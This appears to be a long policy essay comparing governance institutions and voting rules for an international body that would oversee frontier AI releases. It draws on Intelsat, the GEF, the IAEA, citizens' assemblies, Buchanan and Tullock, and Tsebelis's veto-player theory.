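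By that time Intelsat had already chosen its technology and put satellites over every major ocean. The American government had wanted, and got, satellites in a fixed position above the equator. These needed cheaper ground stations, which helped poor countries, but the United States chose them to win influence from the Soviet Union. Poor countries received equal votes in an assembly after most of the decisions that shaped the network had been made.

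### What different voting rules would do

Suppose an AI body has five members, with 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the shares. If each votes for or against a proposal, there are 32 possible combinations. The table shows who could block a proposal under four voting rules and how many of the 32 combinations would pass it.

| What a proposal needs | Who can block it | Combinations that pass it |
|---|---|---|
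| Two-thirds of the shares | The 50% member alone; the 20% and 15% members together; or the 20%, 10% and 5% members together | 11 |
| Two-thirds of the members, which means four of five | Any two members | 6 |
| Both | The 50% member alone, or any two members | 5 |
| Either one | The 50% member with any other; the 20% and 15% members together; or the 20%, 10% and 5% members together | 12 |

With a weighted vote alone, the two smallest members together can't block anything. If a proposal needs a majority of members as well as a majority of weighted votes, those two together can block any proposal, and the largest member can do so alone. Forethought's plan requires both majorities for major decisions, and the EU's Council similarly requires majorities of both states and population. Intelsat's board came closer to the last row, where the largest member needs another member's support to block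 a proposal.

Requiring both majorities makes any decision less likely. If the body had to approve each release, the two smallest members could block a model they fear, but if it only made rules for developers, the largest member alone could block a rule. A double majority would therefore protect the affected public only in a body that already controlled releases, and the country that now controls them would have to give up some of that control.

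### The environment fund and the atomic agency

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects mainly in poorer countries, uses a double majority. A decision put to a formal vote needs the support of both 60 per cent of the participating countries and countries that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. This rule was a compromise between developing countries, which wanted equal votes, as in the UN, and donors, which preferred votes in proportion to money, as in the World Bank. According to GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011), 73 states accepted the fund's present form in March 1994.

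In the example with five members, the largest member could act with any two others under a 60 per cent threshold, but would need any three others under a two-thirds threshold. The fund's Council usually decides by consensus, so the rule matters mainly because members know that neither the donors nor the recipients could win a vote without the other side.

GEF (2024) assigns 16 of the Council's 32 seats to developing countries, 14 to developed countries and two to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most members speak for a group of countries, but in a formal vote they can cast each country's vote separately. A small country therefore keeps its vote when others in its group disagree, unlike a German opposition party in the Bundesrat.

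This rule works more easily in a fund than it would in an AI project, because donors need recipients to run the projects and lose little when a vote is blocked. The fund's founding document is also hard to change. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) calls for the assembly of participants to approve new wording by consensus, and then for the agencies that carry out the projects and the trustee that holds the money to adopt it. Negotiators of an AI body's voting rule should expect it to stay in place for a long time.

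The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses both technical weight and regional balance to fill the seats on its board, but gives every board member one vote. The outgoing board chooses 13 members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all member states elects 22 more under regional quotas. IAEA (2025) reports that Peru, Niger and Togo were among the 11 countries elected in September 2025. During its two-year term, each has the same vote as the United States on whether to report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its nuclear commitments.

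These regional seats carry much more power than Intelsat's did, but countries have long fought over them. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, describes a study that traces the dispute to 1955, two years before the agency existed. Governments have argued about how many seats each region should get, which seats the conference should elect and what qualifies a country for one. In September 2026, twelve member states belonged to no regional group, so they could not sit on the board.

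An AI agency would probably have a harder time choosing its technically advanced members, because each candidate would have a reason to prefer a test it passed. The United States and China would both qualify under any sensible test, but the other members would depend on which test was used. A test based on chips would favour Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, one based on data centres might favour the Gulf states, and one based on published models could favour France.

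### Choosing a chamber by lot

All these bodies give their votes to governments or companies, whereas a chamber chosen by lot would give votes to residents, including people whose government ignores them. No such chamber has had power over AI, but two assemblies on other subjects show what the method involves.

Verhulst and Chwalisz found it hard to name the effect of the 2021 Global Assembly, a climate assembly run by a group of independent organisations. East Belgium, a German-speaking region with about 80,000 people and its own parliament, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019.

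| | Global Assembly | East Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A computer picked 100 places, with more in densely populated areas. Local groups found candidates there, and a second draw balanced age, sex, education and views on climate. | The region draws residents by lot for temporary assemblies. The council is drawn mainly from people who have served in one. |
| Size | 100 members | A council of 24, and assemblies of 25 to 50 |
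| Length | About 11 weeks, online | 18 months on the council, and several weekends in an assembly |
| Powers | To present a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow | The council chooses the subjects. Parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for refusing any. |
| What the authorities did | The UN Secretary-General praised it, but governments had no duty to respond and did not take up its declaration in their agreement. | Parliament and ministers answered the recommendations, accepting some and refusing or postponing others. |

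East Belgium's council and the Global Assembly could both only advise, but they differed in what happened to their advice. Members of East Belgium's parliament had created the council and committed themselves to replying. The Global Assembly's organisers had to persuade nearly 200 governments to listen, and none had promised to do so. The Belgian model is also so small that politicians may run into council members in daily life, which no world body could reproduce.

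A 100-member chamber representing the world's population would have one member for about every 82 million people. The table uses UN population estimates for 2025.

| Region | Population | Exact share of 100 seats | Whole seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4,835 million | 58.7 | 59 |
| Africa | 1,550 million | 18.8 | 19 |
| Europe | 744 million | 9.0 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 million | 8.1 | 8 |
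| Northern America | 388 million | 4.7 | 5 |
| Oceania | 47 million | 0.6 | 0 |

Ordinary rounding would produce 101 seats instead of 100, so each region first receives its whole number of seats, and the three left over go to the regions with the largest fractions. Oceania narrowly misses getting a seat, although rising seas threaten some of its countries and Australia has already had an AI agent in its Medicare website. The organisers could guarantee every region a seat, but this would cause some malapportionment.

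India would have about 18 of the 100 members, China 17 and the United States 4. The nine founders in Forethought's plan would have about 9 members between them, although they would hold 67 per cent of the shares. Peru would average less than half a seat, so in a lottery with no quotas, about two draws in three would include nobody from Peru.

Several assemblies of residents have already discussed AI on a smaller scale. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists examples in Snohomish and Utah in the United States and suggests a permanent "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from giving views to overseeing developers. Developers have also run their own consultations. In a talk that demnext summarises in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz criticises these because the companies choose the questions, can ignore the answers and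 sometimes exclude people who know nothing about AI. A chamber that wanted to discuss whether to release a model at all would need a host other than a developer.

### Why a leading state would join

The United States already has legal authority over most frontier developers, so it has no obvious reason to share that authority. Forethought replies that the country has done something similar before. In the early 1960s, the United States had the best satellite technology and enough money to go ahead alone, but it committed itself to an international system before consulting anyone because it wanted to impress developing countries and outdo the Soviet Union.

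The United States also needed other countries more than that suggests, because international satellite telephone calls required foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. OpenAI needs much less from Peru to sell a model there.

Forethought thinks AI gives the allies other kinds of leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot replace, and the United States also relies on foreign researchers. Allies could offer money and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or build a rival project together. Forethought advises the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating, as the Europeans did in 1964.

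These threats have weaknesses. ASML depends on American parts, so the US government could retaliate. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, which would not be in the founders' coalition. American developers can still raise money on the stock market without giving any foreign government a vote. President Trump has also rejected "globalist" regulation of AI. Forethought accepts that many of the demands look unlikely now and expects them to become realistic only if governments come to believe AGI is close.

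It also answers that the United States would give up very little, since it would keep 52 per cent of the votes and a veto over everything. That makes American membership more plausible but gives everyone else less reason to value the project. The founders' vote on major decisions is the one real concession, so whether negotiators keep it would be a good test of any future version.

China could stay out and build a rival project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up Intersputnik, which remained small. China, however, has frontier developers and, according to the World Internet Conference, has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Countries that Forethought's plan would cut off from AI trade could turn to China. That would weaken the penalty for staying out and leave the world with two projects racing each other.

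States would have even less reason to accept a veto for 100 people chosen by lot. They might accept a chamber that could only ask questions and demand written answers, since East Belgium's parliament gave up no more than that. Such a chamber also would not need the consent of every leading state. The EU, for example, could require any developer that sells a frontier model there to answer the chamber's questions, although the developer could still ignore the chamber's advice.

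### Whether weighted votes would entrench the strong

Members with the most votes can use them to protect their position. The environment fund's rule counts past contributions, so a country that has been rich for decades keeps an advantage over one that could not pay until recently. In Forethought's plan, the American majority comes from a fixed share that other countries could not dilute by investing more.

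Intelsat is the best evidence that a dominant member can lose voting power peacefully. Within nine years, the United States went from holding 61 per cent of the vote to a cap of 40 per cent, and other members gained a way to outvote it. But the United States had agreed to renegotiate when everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that if the American lead in AI grows instead, the United States may not want the same bargain.

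The draft treaty schedules the renegotiation for no later than five years after the project develops AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the members would already have decided what principles to train into the system and who could use it, and the United States might need its partners much less. A treaty could instead lower the largest voting share to 40 per cent on a fixed date before AGI. The switches and divided model weights might also give the partners some protection, if nobody found a way round them.

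Votes could also be weighted by how much each country uses AI, much as Intelsat's board weighted votes by use. Use by hundreds of millions of people in India might then give the country a large vote even if it invested nothing in data centres. But use is a poor measure of who bears the risk, because a model can harm people who never use it. Giving each country an equal vote would cover these people better, though Peru would have the same say as Saint Kitts and Nevis.

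### People who cannot be voted out

Unlike a senator, a member chosen by lot can't be voted out for ignoring the public. Lagerspetz's test of representation is also a problem, because nobody authorises the members of such a chamber to speak for them. A farmer in Kenya may share a region and an age group with a member but none of her views.

Supporters can answer that members chosen by lot have no campaign donors to please and no career to protect. Short terms limit the damage one person can do, and the rules can require members to declare gifts, publish their reasons and leave if they take a bribe. The public also can't vote out the executives who judged GPT-6 Astra safe enough to release. This strengthens the case for a chamber chosen by lot as a check on developers, but it doesn't make the chamber accountable.

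A randomly selected chamber could also disagree with the majority of the world's people by chance, which is a problem if its vote is final. Suppose 55 per cent of the world's people oppose a release and 45 per cent support it. In a random sample of 100, supporters would have a majority about 13 per cent of the time. A larger chamber would make this less likely, but would cost more and leave each member less time to speak.

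Members would also depend on whoever explained the evidence to them. Rose would have the public set the values and priorities and leave the technical work to experts. For a frontier release, the chamber might decide how much risk is acceptable, and the experts might estimate how much there is. But experts often disagree, and some work for the developer, so the choice of whom to invite could decide the result. An independent secretariat could let each side name some witnesses and members call others.

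Rose also argues that consulting the public would win back trust, citing Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 while the state introduced new forms of online consultation. Taiwan also elected a different government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so consultation probably explains only part of the rise.

These problems are much less serious if the chamber can only delay a release. If it could hold a model back for, say, 60 days and require the weighted board to respond publicly to its reasons, a mistaken majority would delay the release by two months, and elected governments would still make the final decision. If the board then released the model anyway, people who feared it would have had a hearing and some time to prepare.

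## Accountability and speed compared across the cases

If a chamber chosen by lot had delayed GPT-6 Astra by 60 days, the time from OpenAI's first warning to the rollout would have more than tripled, from 27 days to 87. The value of such a delay depends on whom it protects and whether anyone can use the extra time.

| Institution | Represents | Who selects the members | Strongest power | Who can remove them | Time taken | Does the power reach a developer? |
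|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | The company | The company | Release or withhold a model | The company | 27 days from first warning on GPT-6 Astra to rollout | Yes |
| US Senate | States | Voters in each state | Block a federal law | The same voters, every six years | 40 days to strike the ban on state AI laws | Only through legislation |
| Bundesrat | German state governments | State cabinets | Veto some laws, delay others | State cabinets, at any time | 53 of the 149 days spent on Germany's AI law | No |
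| Council of the EU | National governments | National governments | Block an EU law | Each government, for its own minister | 250 days for the Digital Omnibus, with the other EU institutions | Only through legislation |
| European Commission | The EU as a whole | National governments and the European Parliament | Withdraw a model from the EU market or fine its developer | The European Parliament, by two-thirds | No deadline | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
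| Committee of the Regions | Regions and municipalities | National governments | Give an opinion | Local voters or assemblies, by ending a member's local office | 169 days after the Omnibus proposal | No |
| Australia's joint AI committee | Voters in districts and states | The two houses of parliament | Question witnesses and recommend laws | The two houses | 12 days from disclosure to hearing | Only if the developer sends a witness |
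| Governor of Texas | Residents of Texas | Voters | Pause grid connections and permits | Voters | Grid pause of at least 117 days | Its data centres, not its models |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Governments | Discuss AI and publish a summary | Governments | Almost 22 months from decision to first session | No |
| AI summits | Invited states | Governments | Obtain voluntary promises | Governments | 6 months from Bletchley to the Seoul promises | Only if the developer agrees |
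| African Union | 55 states | Governments | Adopt a common position | Governments | About a month from ministers' approval of its AI strategy to the Executive Council's | No |
| Forethought's proposed project | Mainly investor states | Governments | Block a release | Governments | Unknown | Yes |

The times are only loosely comparable, because some cover a single vote and others a whole law. Of the existing public bodies in the table, only the European Commission can take a model off a market, and voters cannot directly remove the Commission. American senators and the governor of Texas answer directly to voters, but none of them can stop a release under current law.

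### The cost of requiring more agreement

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Their answer, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, adds up two costs for an individual member:

- **External costs** are the harm she suffers from decisions that go against her. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then refuse.
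- **Decision costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement, along with the value of good decisions that never happen. They rise steeply near unanimity, because each member can hold out for a better deal and the others cannot turn to someone else.

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total. Buchanan and Tullock find no general reason for that to be a simple majority.

As an invented example, suppose ten countries vote on each release of a frontier model, and *k* of them must agree for it to go ahead. Let the external cost to each country be 4 × (10 − *k*)² points and the decision cost *k*² points.

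| Countries that must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decisions cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 175 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 100 | **172** |
| 7 | 36 | 49 | 85 | 183 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 | **80** | 208 |
| 9 | 4 | 81 | 85 | 247 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

At first, the best rule requires approval from eight of the ten countries. Delay may then become more harmful, perhaps because criminals are already exploiting a flaw that the new model could help repair. If this triples the burden of reaching a decision, the best threshold falls to six.

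Buchanan and Tullock also compare these totals with the cost of having no collective decision, which here means letting companies release what they like. Suppose this costs each country 190 points. At the original cost of delay, every threshold in the table has a lower total. If delay costs three times as much, thresholds of five, six and seven still do, but a body that kept its old threshold of eight would be worse than having no body at all.

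The present arrangement resembles an extreme case in the same chapter, in which any one member can act for the whole group. In the chapter's example, any resident of a town can order repairs to her own street at everyone's expense, so the town spends far too much on roads. Similarly, any of several developers can release a model and leave other people with much of the risk. Buchanan and Tullock think the average taxpayer would be better off if a single commissioner made all the road decisions. By the same reasoning, most people might be better off even with one regulator holding sole power over releases, though they would depend heavily on that regulator's judgement.

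The model assumes that members choose the threshold before they know whether they will usually win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock concede that the model has little relevance where one group is dominant and knows it. Frontier AI is close to this situation because the United States knows that it hosts most of the developers and Peru knows that it hosts none. If delay harms the United States three times as much as it harms Peru, the model implies that the Americans will want a threshold of six and the Peruvians eight, but it provides no way to settle the disagreement.

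### How extra vetoes narrow the choices

When several veto players must all consent to a change, only changes that all of them prefer to the present rule can pass. George Tsebelis calls this set of changes the "winset" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because the new player can reject a proposal but cannot make the others accept one they dislike.

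For example, suppose that the law requires no waiting period before a release, and that each veto player prefers the option closer to its ideal.

| Veto players | Waiting periods that could pass |
|---|---|
| A chamber that wants 60 days | Anything under 120 days |
| The same, plus a chamber that wants 20 days | Anything under 40 days |
| The same, plus a chamber that wants 40 days | Anything under 40 days |
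| The same, plus a president who wants no waiting period | None |

The chamber that wants 40 days makes no difference, because its position lies between those of the other two. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". The president, by contrast, makes any change impossible.

Removing vetoes can speed up decisions. Tsebelis cites the Single European Act of 1987, which replaced unanimity with qualified-majority voting on many subjects in the Council. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. However, *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the usual view that countries with more veto players find it harder to adapt their policies but easier to keep their commitments. A developer or a poorer country might value a rule on access to AI more if the next government could not easily repeal it.

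Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue in *The Bicameral Legislature* that a second chamber always adds to the time and effort of reaching a decision, so it makes sense only if it represents people on a different basis from the first. In their example, 39,601 voters are divided into 199 districts of 199 people each. A minority of 10,000 voters (25 per cent) could control a single chamber if 100 of them were in each of 100 districts. If a second chamber had districts that cut evenly across those of the first, a typical successful coalition would need about 17,500 voters (44 per cent).

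Buchanan and Tullock admit that no real legislature has such districts, but the principle is useful for AI. A second chamber appointed by the same governments as the first would mostly add delay. A chamber chosen by lot might also block bargains that governments make at their residents' expense.

### What studies of legislatures have found

*Temporal Strategies* (Garwe, Engst and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,966 bills that German governments or their parties got through the Bundestag between 1998 and 2013. Only 41, about 2 per cent, failed to become law. The study compared how long bills spent in the Bundestag when an approaching state election could change the Bundesrat majority and when it could not.

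| What the government could expect in the Bundesrat | Average days in the Bundestag, bills needing the Bundesrat's consent | Average days, other bills |
|---|---|---|
| It might lose its majority | 49 | 73 |
| No change of majority | 73 | 85 |
| It might gain a majority | 109 | 100 |

Governments apparently hurried bills through before they could lose their majority in the Bundesrat, and delayed them when they hoped to gain one. The effect was larger where the Bundesrat had a full veto. The evidence is fairly thin, because only 71 bills were of the first kind and 49 of the second. The figures also leave out the time the Bundesrat took. Still, a developer that expects a stricter regulator next year has the same reason to hurry. A long gap between passing a law to slow releases and enforcing it could therefore lead developers to release sooner.

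The Bundesrat may have more influence, and do more harm, than the low failure rate suggests. Manow and Burkhart's *Legislative Self-Restraint Under Divided Government in Germany, 1976–2002* (2007) starts from a model in which a government facing a hostile Bundesrat usually restrains itself instead of starting an open fight. If that is right, the Bundesrat also influences legislation by leading governments to soften bills or never introduce them. According to the Venice Commission's *Report on Bicameralism*, German critics complain that the chamber can block laws and serve party politics.

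Studies of Brazil and Italy support the theory that disagreement between chambers slows legislation. Hiroi (2008) used data on more than 3,000 Brazilian bills submitted since 1988 in *The Dynamics of Lawmaking in a Bicameral Legislature*, and found that bills were more likely to be rejected or delayed when the two chambers had different majorities or equal powers. Italy's two chambers have the same powers, and *‘Useless Approvals’. Italian Bicameralism and its Decisional Capacity* found that between 1979 and 2018, bills were more likely to pass one chamber and never become law when the chambers' preferences differed.

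Legislatures sometimes pass more laws with two chambers than with one. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* looks at the four US states that have changed their number of chambers. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average with two chambers, while Nebraska passed more with one. A possible reason for the higher output is that a second chamber can propose laws as well as reject them. The article calls its data merely illustrative, since four states over 150 years cannot establish much. The data also do not refute Tsebelis, whose result concerns which changes could pass, not how many laws a legislature produces.

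Delay also does not guarantee careful review. Brown and Garlick (2023) argue in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* that legislators need time and resources to evaluate the other chamber's bills. They found that more professional US state legislatures were more likely to do so. A chamber for frontier AI without technical staff might delay a model for 60 days and learn little about it.

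Malapportionment seems to matter most when a legislature distributes money. *The Value of a Vote* (Samuels and Snyder, 2001) measured it in 78 countries, and it is generally worse in second chambers than in first ones. *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (Clemens and Veuger, 2021) found that, across four US Covid relief packages, each additional senator or representative per million residents predicted another $670 of aid per person for state and local governments. Wyoming has about five members of Congress per million residents and California about 1.4, so the estimate implies a gap of roughly $2,500 per person.

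The extra representation also predicted 7,755 more vaccinations per 100,000 residents, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Federal Fiscal Aid to State and Local Governments and COVID-19 Mortality*. Small states had no visible advantage in the Senate's votes on AI, but those votes did not divide up a large fund. An international AI body that distributed computing power or early access to models might well favour overrepresented members.

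### What happens if nobody decides

Tsebelis argues that judging whether vetoes are good or bad requires first judging the rule they preserve. Whether vetoes over frontier AI decisions are good therefore depends on what rule applies if no decision is made.

| | Veto over new rules | Veto over releases |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides | Companies continue to release models | The model stays back |
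| Who gains from a 60-day delay | Developers and their customers | People whom the model might harm |
| Who bears the cost | People whom the rule would protect | Developers, and people whom the model would help |

A small country that fears frontier models should therefore ask for a veto over releases. If every member could veto new rules instead, the United States could block them while American companies kept releasing models.

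Legislators can also set a date on which the default changes, like the August deadline that sped up the Digital Omnibus. Congress could pass a law requiring developers to get approval for their most dangerous models from a fixed date unless Congress agrees on something else first, which would give developers a reason to want a decision.

A veto over releases can also harm people. If a body had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from everyone for 60 days, the flaws the model found would have stayed unfixed for longer. Exempting vetted defenders would avoid much of this harm, but somebody would have to choose them.

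Chesterman gives examples of regulators intervening too much and too little. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, while governments let the harms of social media grow for two decades. He also cites the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: early action is easy, but regulators don't yet know the risks, and by the time they do, action has become expensive.

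When a company plans to publish a frontier model's weights, a short, needless delay is usually a safer mistake than releasing them too soon, because officials can end the delay but cannot reverse the release. The case for delay is weaker when the model runs only on the company's computers, because the company can withdraw it.

### Ways to decide faster

One remedy is a deadline after which silence counts as consent. As the Bundesrat's *Legislative initiatives* explains, the chamber must raise an objection within two weeks of a bill's arrival or the end of mediation. For laws that need its consent, the only time limit is a "reasonable period". Under EU merger control, companies may treat a merger as approved if the Commission does not decide by the deadline, which is normally 25 working days for a first review. A body for AI releases could similarly have 30 days to object, after which a release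 would count as approved.

Such a deadline would favour large members with many specialists. A Kenyan representative with two advisers may not get through a 244-page model card and commission her own tests in a month, and her silence would count as agreement. Companies could also submit incomplete information. In EU merger reviews, the clock starts only once the file is complete, but companies often spend months in talks with officials beforehand, so some of the delay moves to an earlier stage. For the most dangerous models, treating silence as refusal would be safer.

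Temporary emergency powers can cut decision time to hours. One official could immediately order a company to hold back a model, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the full body confirmed it. But the official may stretch the power or avoid the review. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must generally end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 President Obama continued operations in Libya past that limit, and his administration argued that they did not count as hostilities.

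An emergency power over AI would therefore need a narrow definition and automatic review. It should probably cover only orders to hold a model back, because a government that could also use it to approve a release might cite national security to skip the vote.

Members could instead agree in advance on the test results that would trigger a hold. Most of the bargaining would then happen before there was a particular model to argue about. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to agree more easily on general rules than on individual cases, because people cannot tell how a general rule will affect them.

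*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto of this kind over the transfer and deployment of AI research that could have military uses. Affected communities would share the power to decide. Thresholds set beforehand, such as a credible plan to use a system for surveillance of marginalised groups, would trigger the veto, and decisions would be open to appeal. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile groups could capture the process and that institutions may resist it. Their mathematical model cannot show that the veto would work, because it assumes perfect enforcement wherever a veto exists.

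Members who agree on a threshold must also agree on who decides whether a model has crossed it. For GPT-6 Astra, a hold triggered by OpenAI's first warning would have begun 25 days sooner than one triggered by its Critical rating. If OpenAI's own statements could trigger a hold, the company would have a reason to word them differently. An outside tester would have to decide instead, and members would need to update the tests as models improved.

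Standing representatives with access to confidential information could act before the public knows about a model. For example, a few with security clearance could have read OpenAI's confidential report on Astra's safeguards, questioned the staff and voted before release.

The objection is that outsiders could not tell whether the representatives had done this well. In the United States, a few congressional leaders receive secret briefings on intelligence programmes. After a briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand to express his concerns and complain that secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. Representatives in that position can lend a decision legitimacy without having much influence on it. They would need advisers with security clearance, the right to publish their votes with brief reasons, and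 the power to impose at least a short delay.

### Whether slower bodies are more accountable

The cases in the table show that a body can be slow without being accountable, although some institutions are slow because consultation, explanation and review take time. The UN Dialogue was the slowest to start and cannot make a developer answer a question. The Committee of the Regions gave its opinion too late to influence the Omnibus, and xAI's data centre kept running while residents of Memphis waited for their appeal.

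Some faster bodies did better on accountability. Voters can remove the senators who struck the ban on state AI laws. Australia's committee soon got a public apology from OpenAI, although it could not punish the company. Italy's data-protection authority had real power over OpenAI in 2023 and used it quickly.

The lawsuit over SpaceXAI's turbines in Mississippi is the best evidence that slower procedures provide more accountability. It has moved slowly, but a judge has rejected the company's main defence and could still impose penalties. A faster procedure might have given the residents less chance to present evidence. But the court, unlike the UN Dialogue, can impose consequences. Accountability requires that power, and extra time does not create it.

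A dozen institutions with different tasks are too few to establish a general relationship between speed and accountability, but they suggest that time helps mainly when it comes before the decision and somebody is ready to use it. A 30-day hold on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have let the public see the UK AI Security Institute's findings on each model before launch, if the institute had worked at the same pace. A month's delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but OpenAI spent nearly two months replacing GPT-6.1 Astra when the company itself was dissatisfied with the model.
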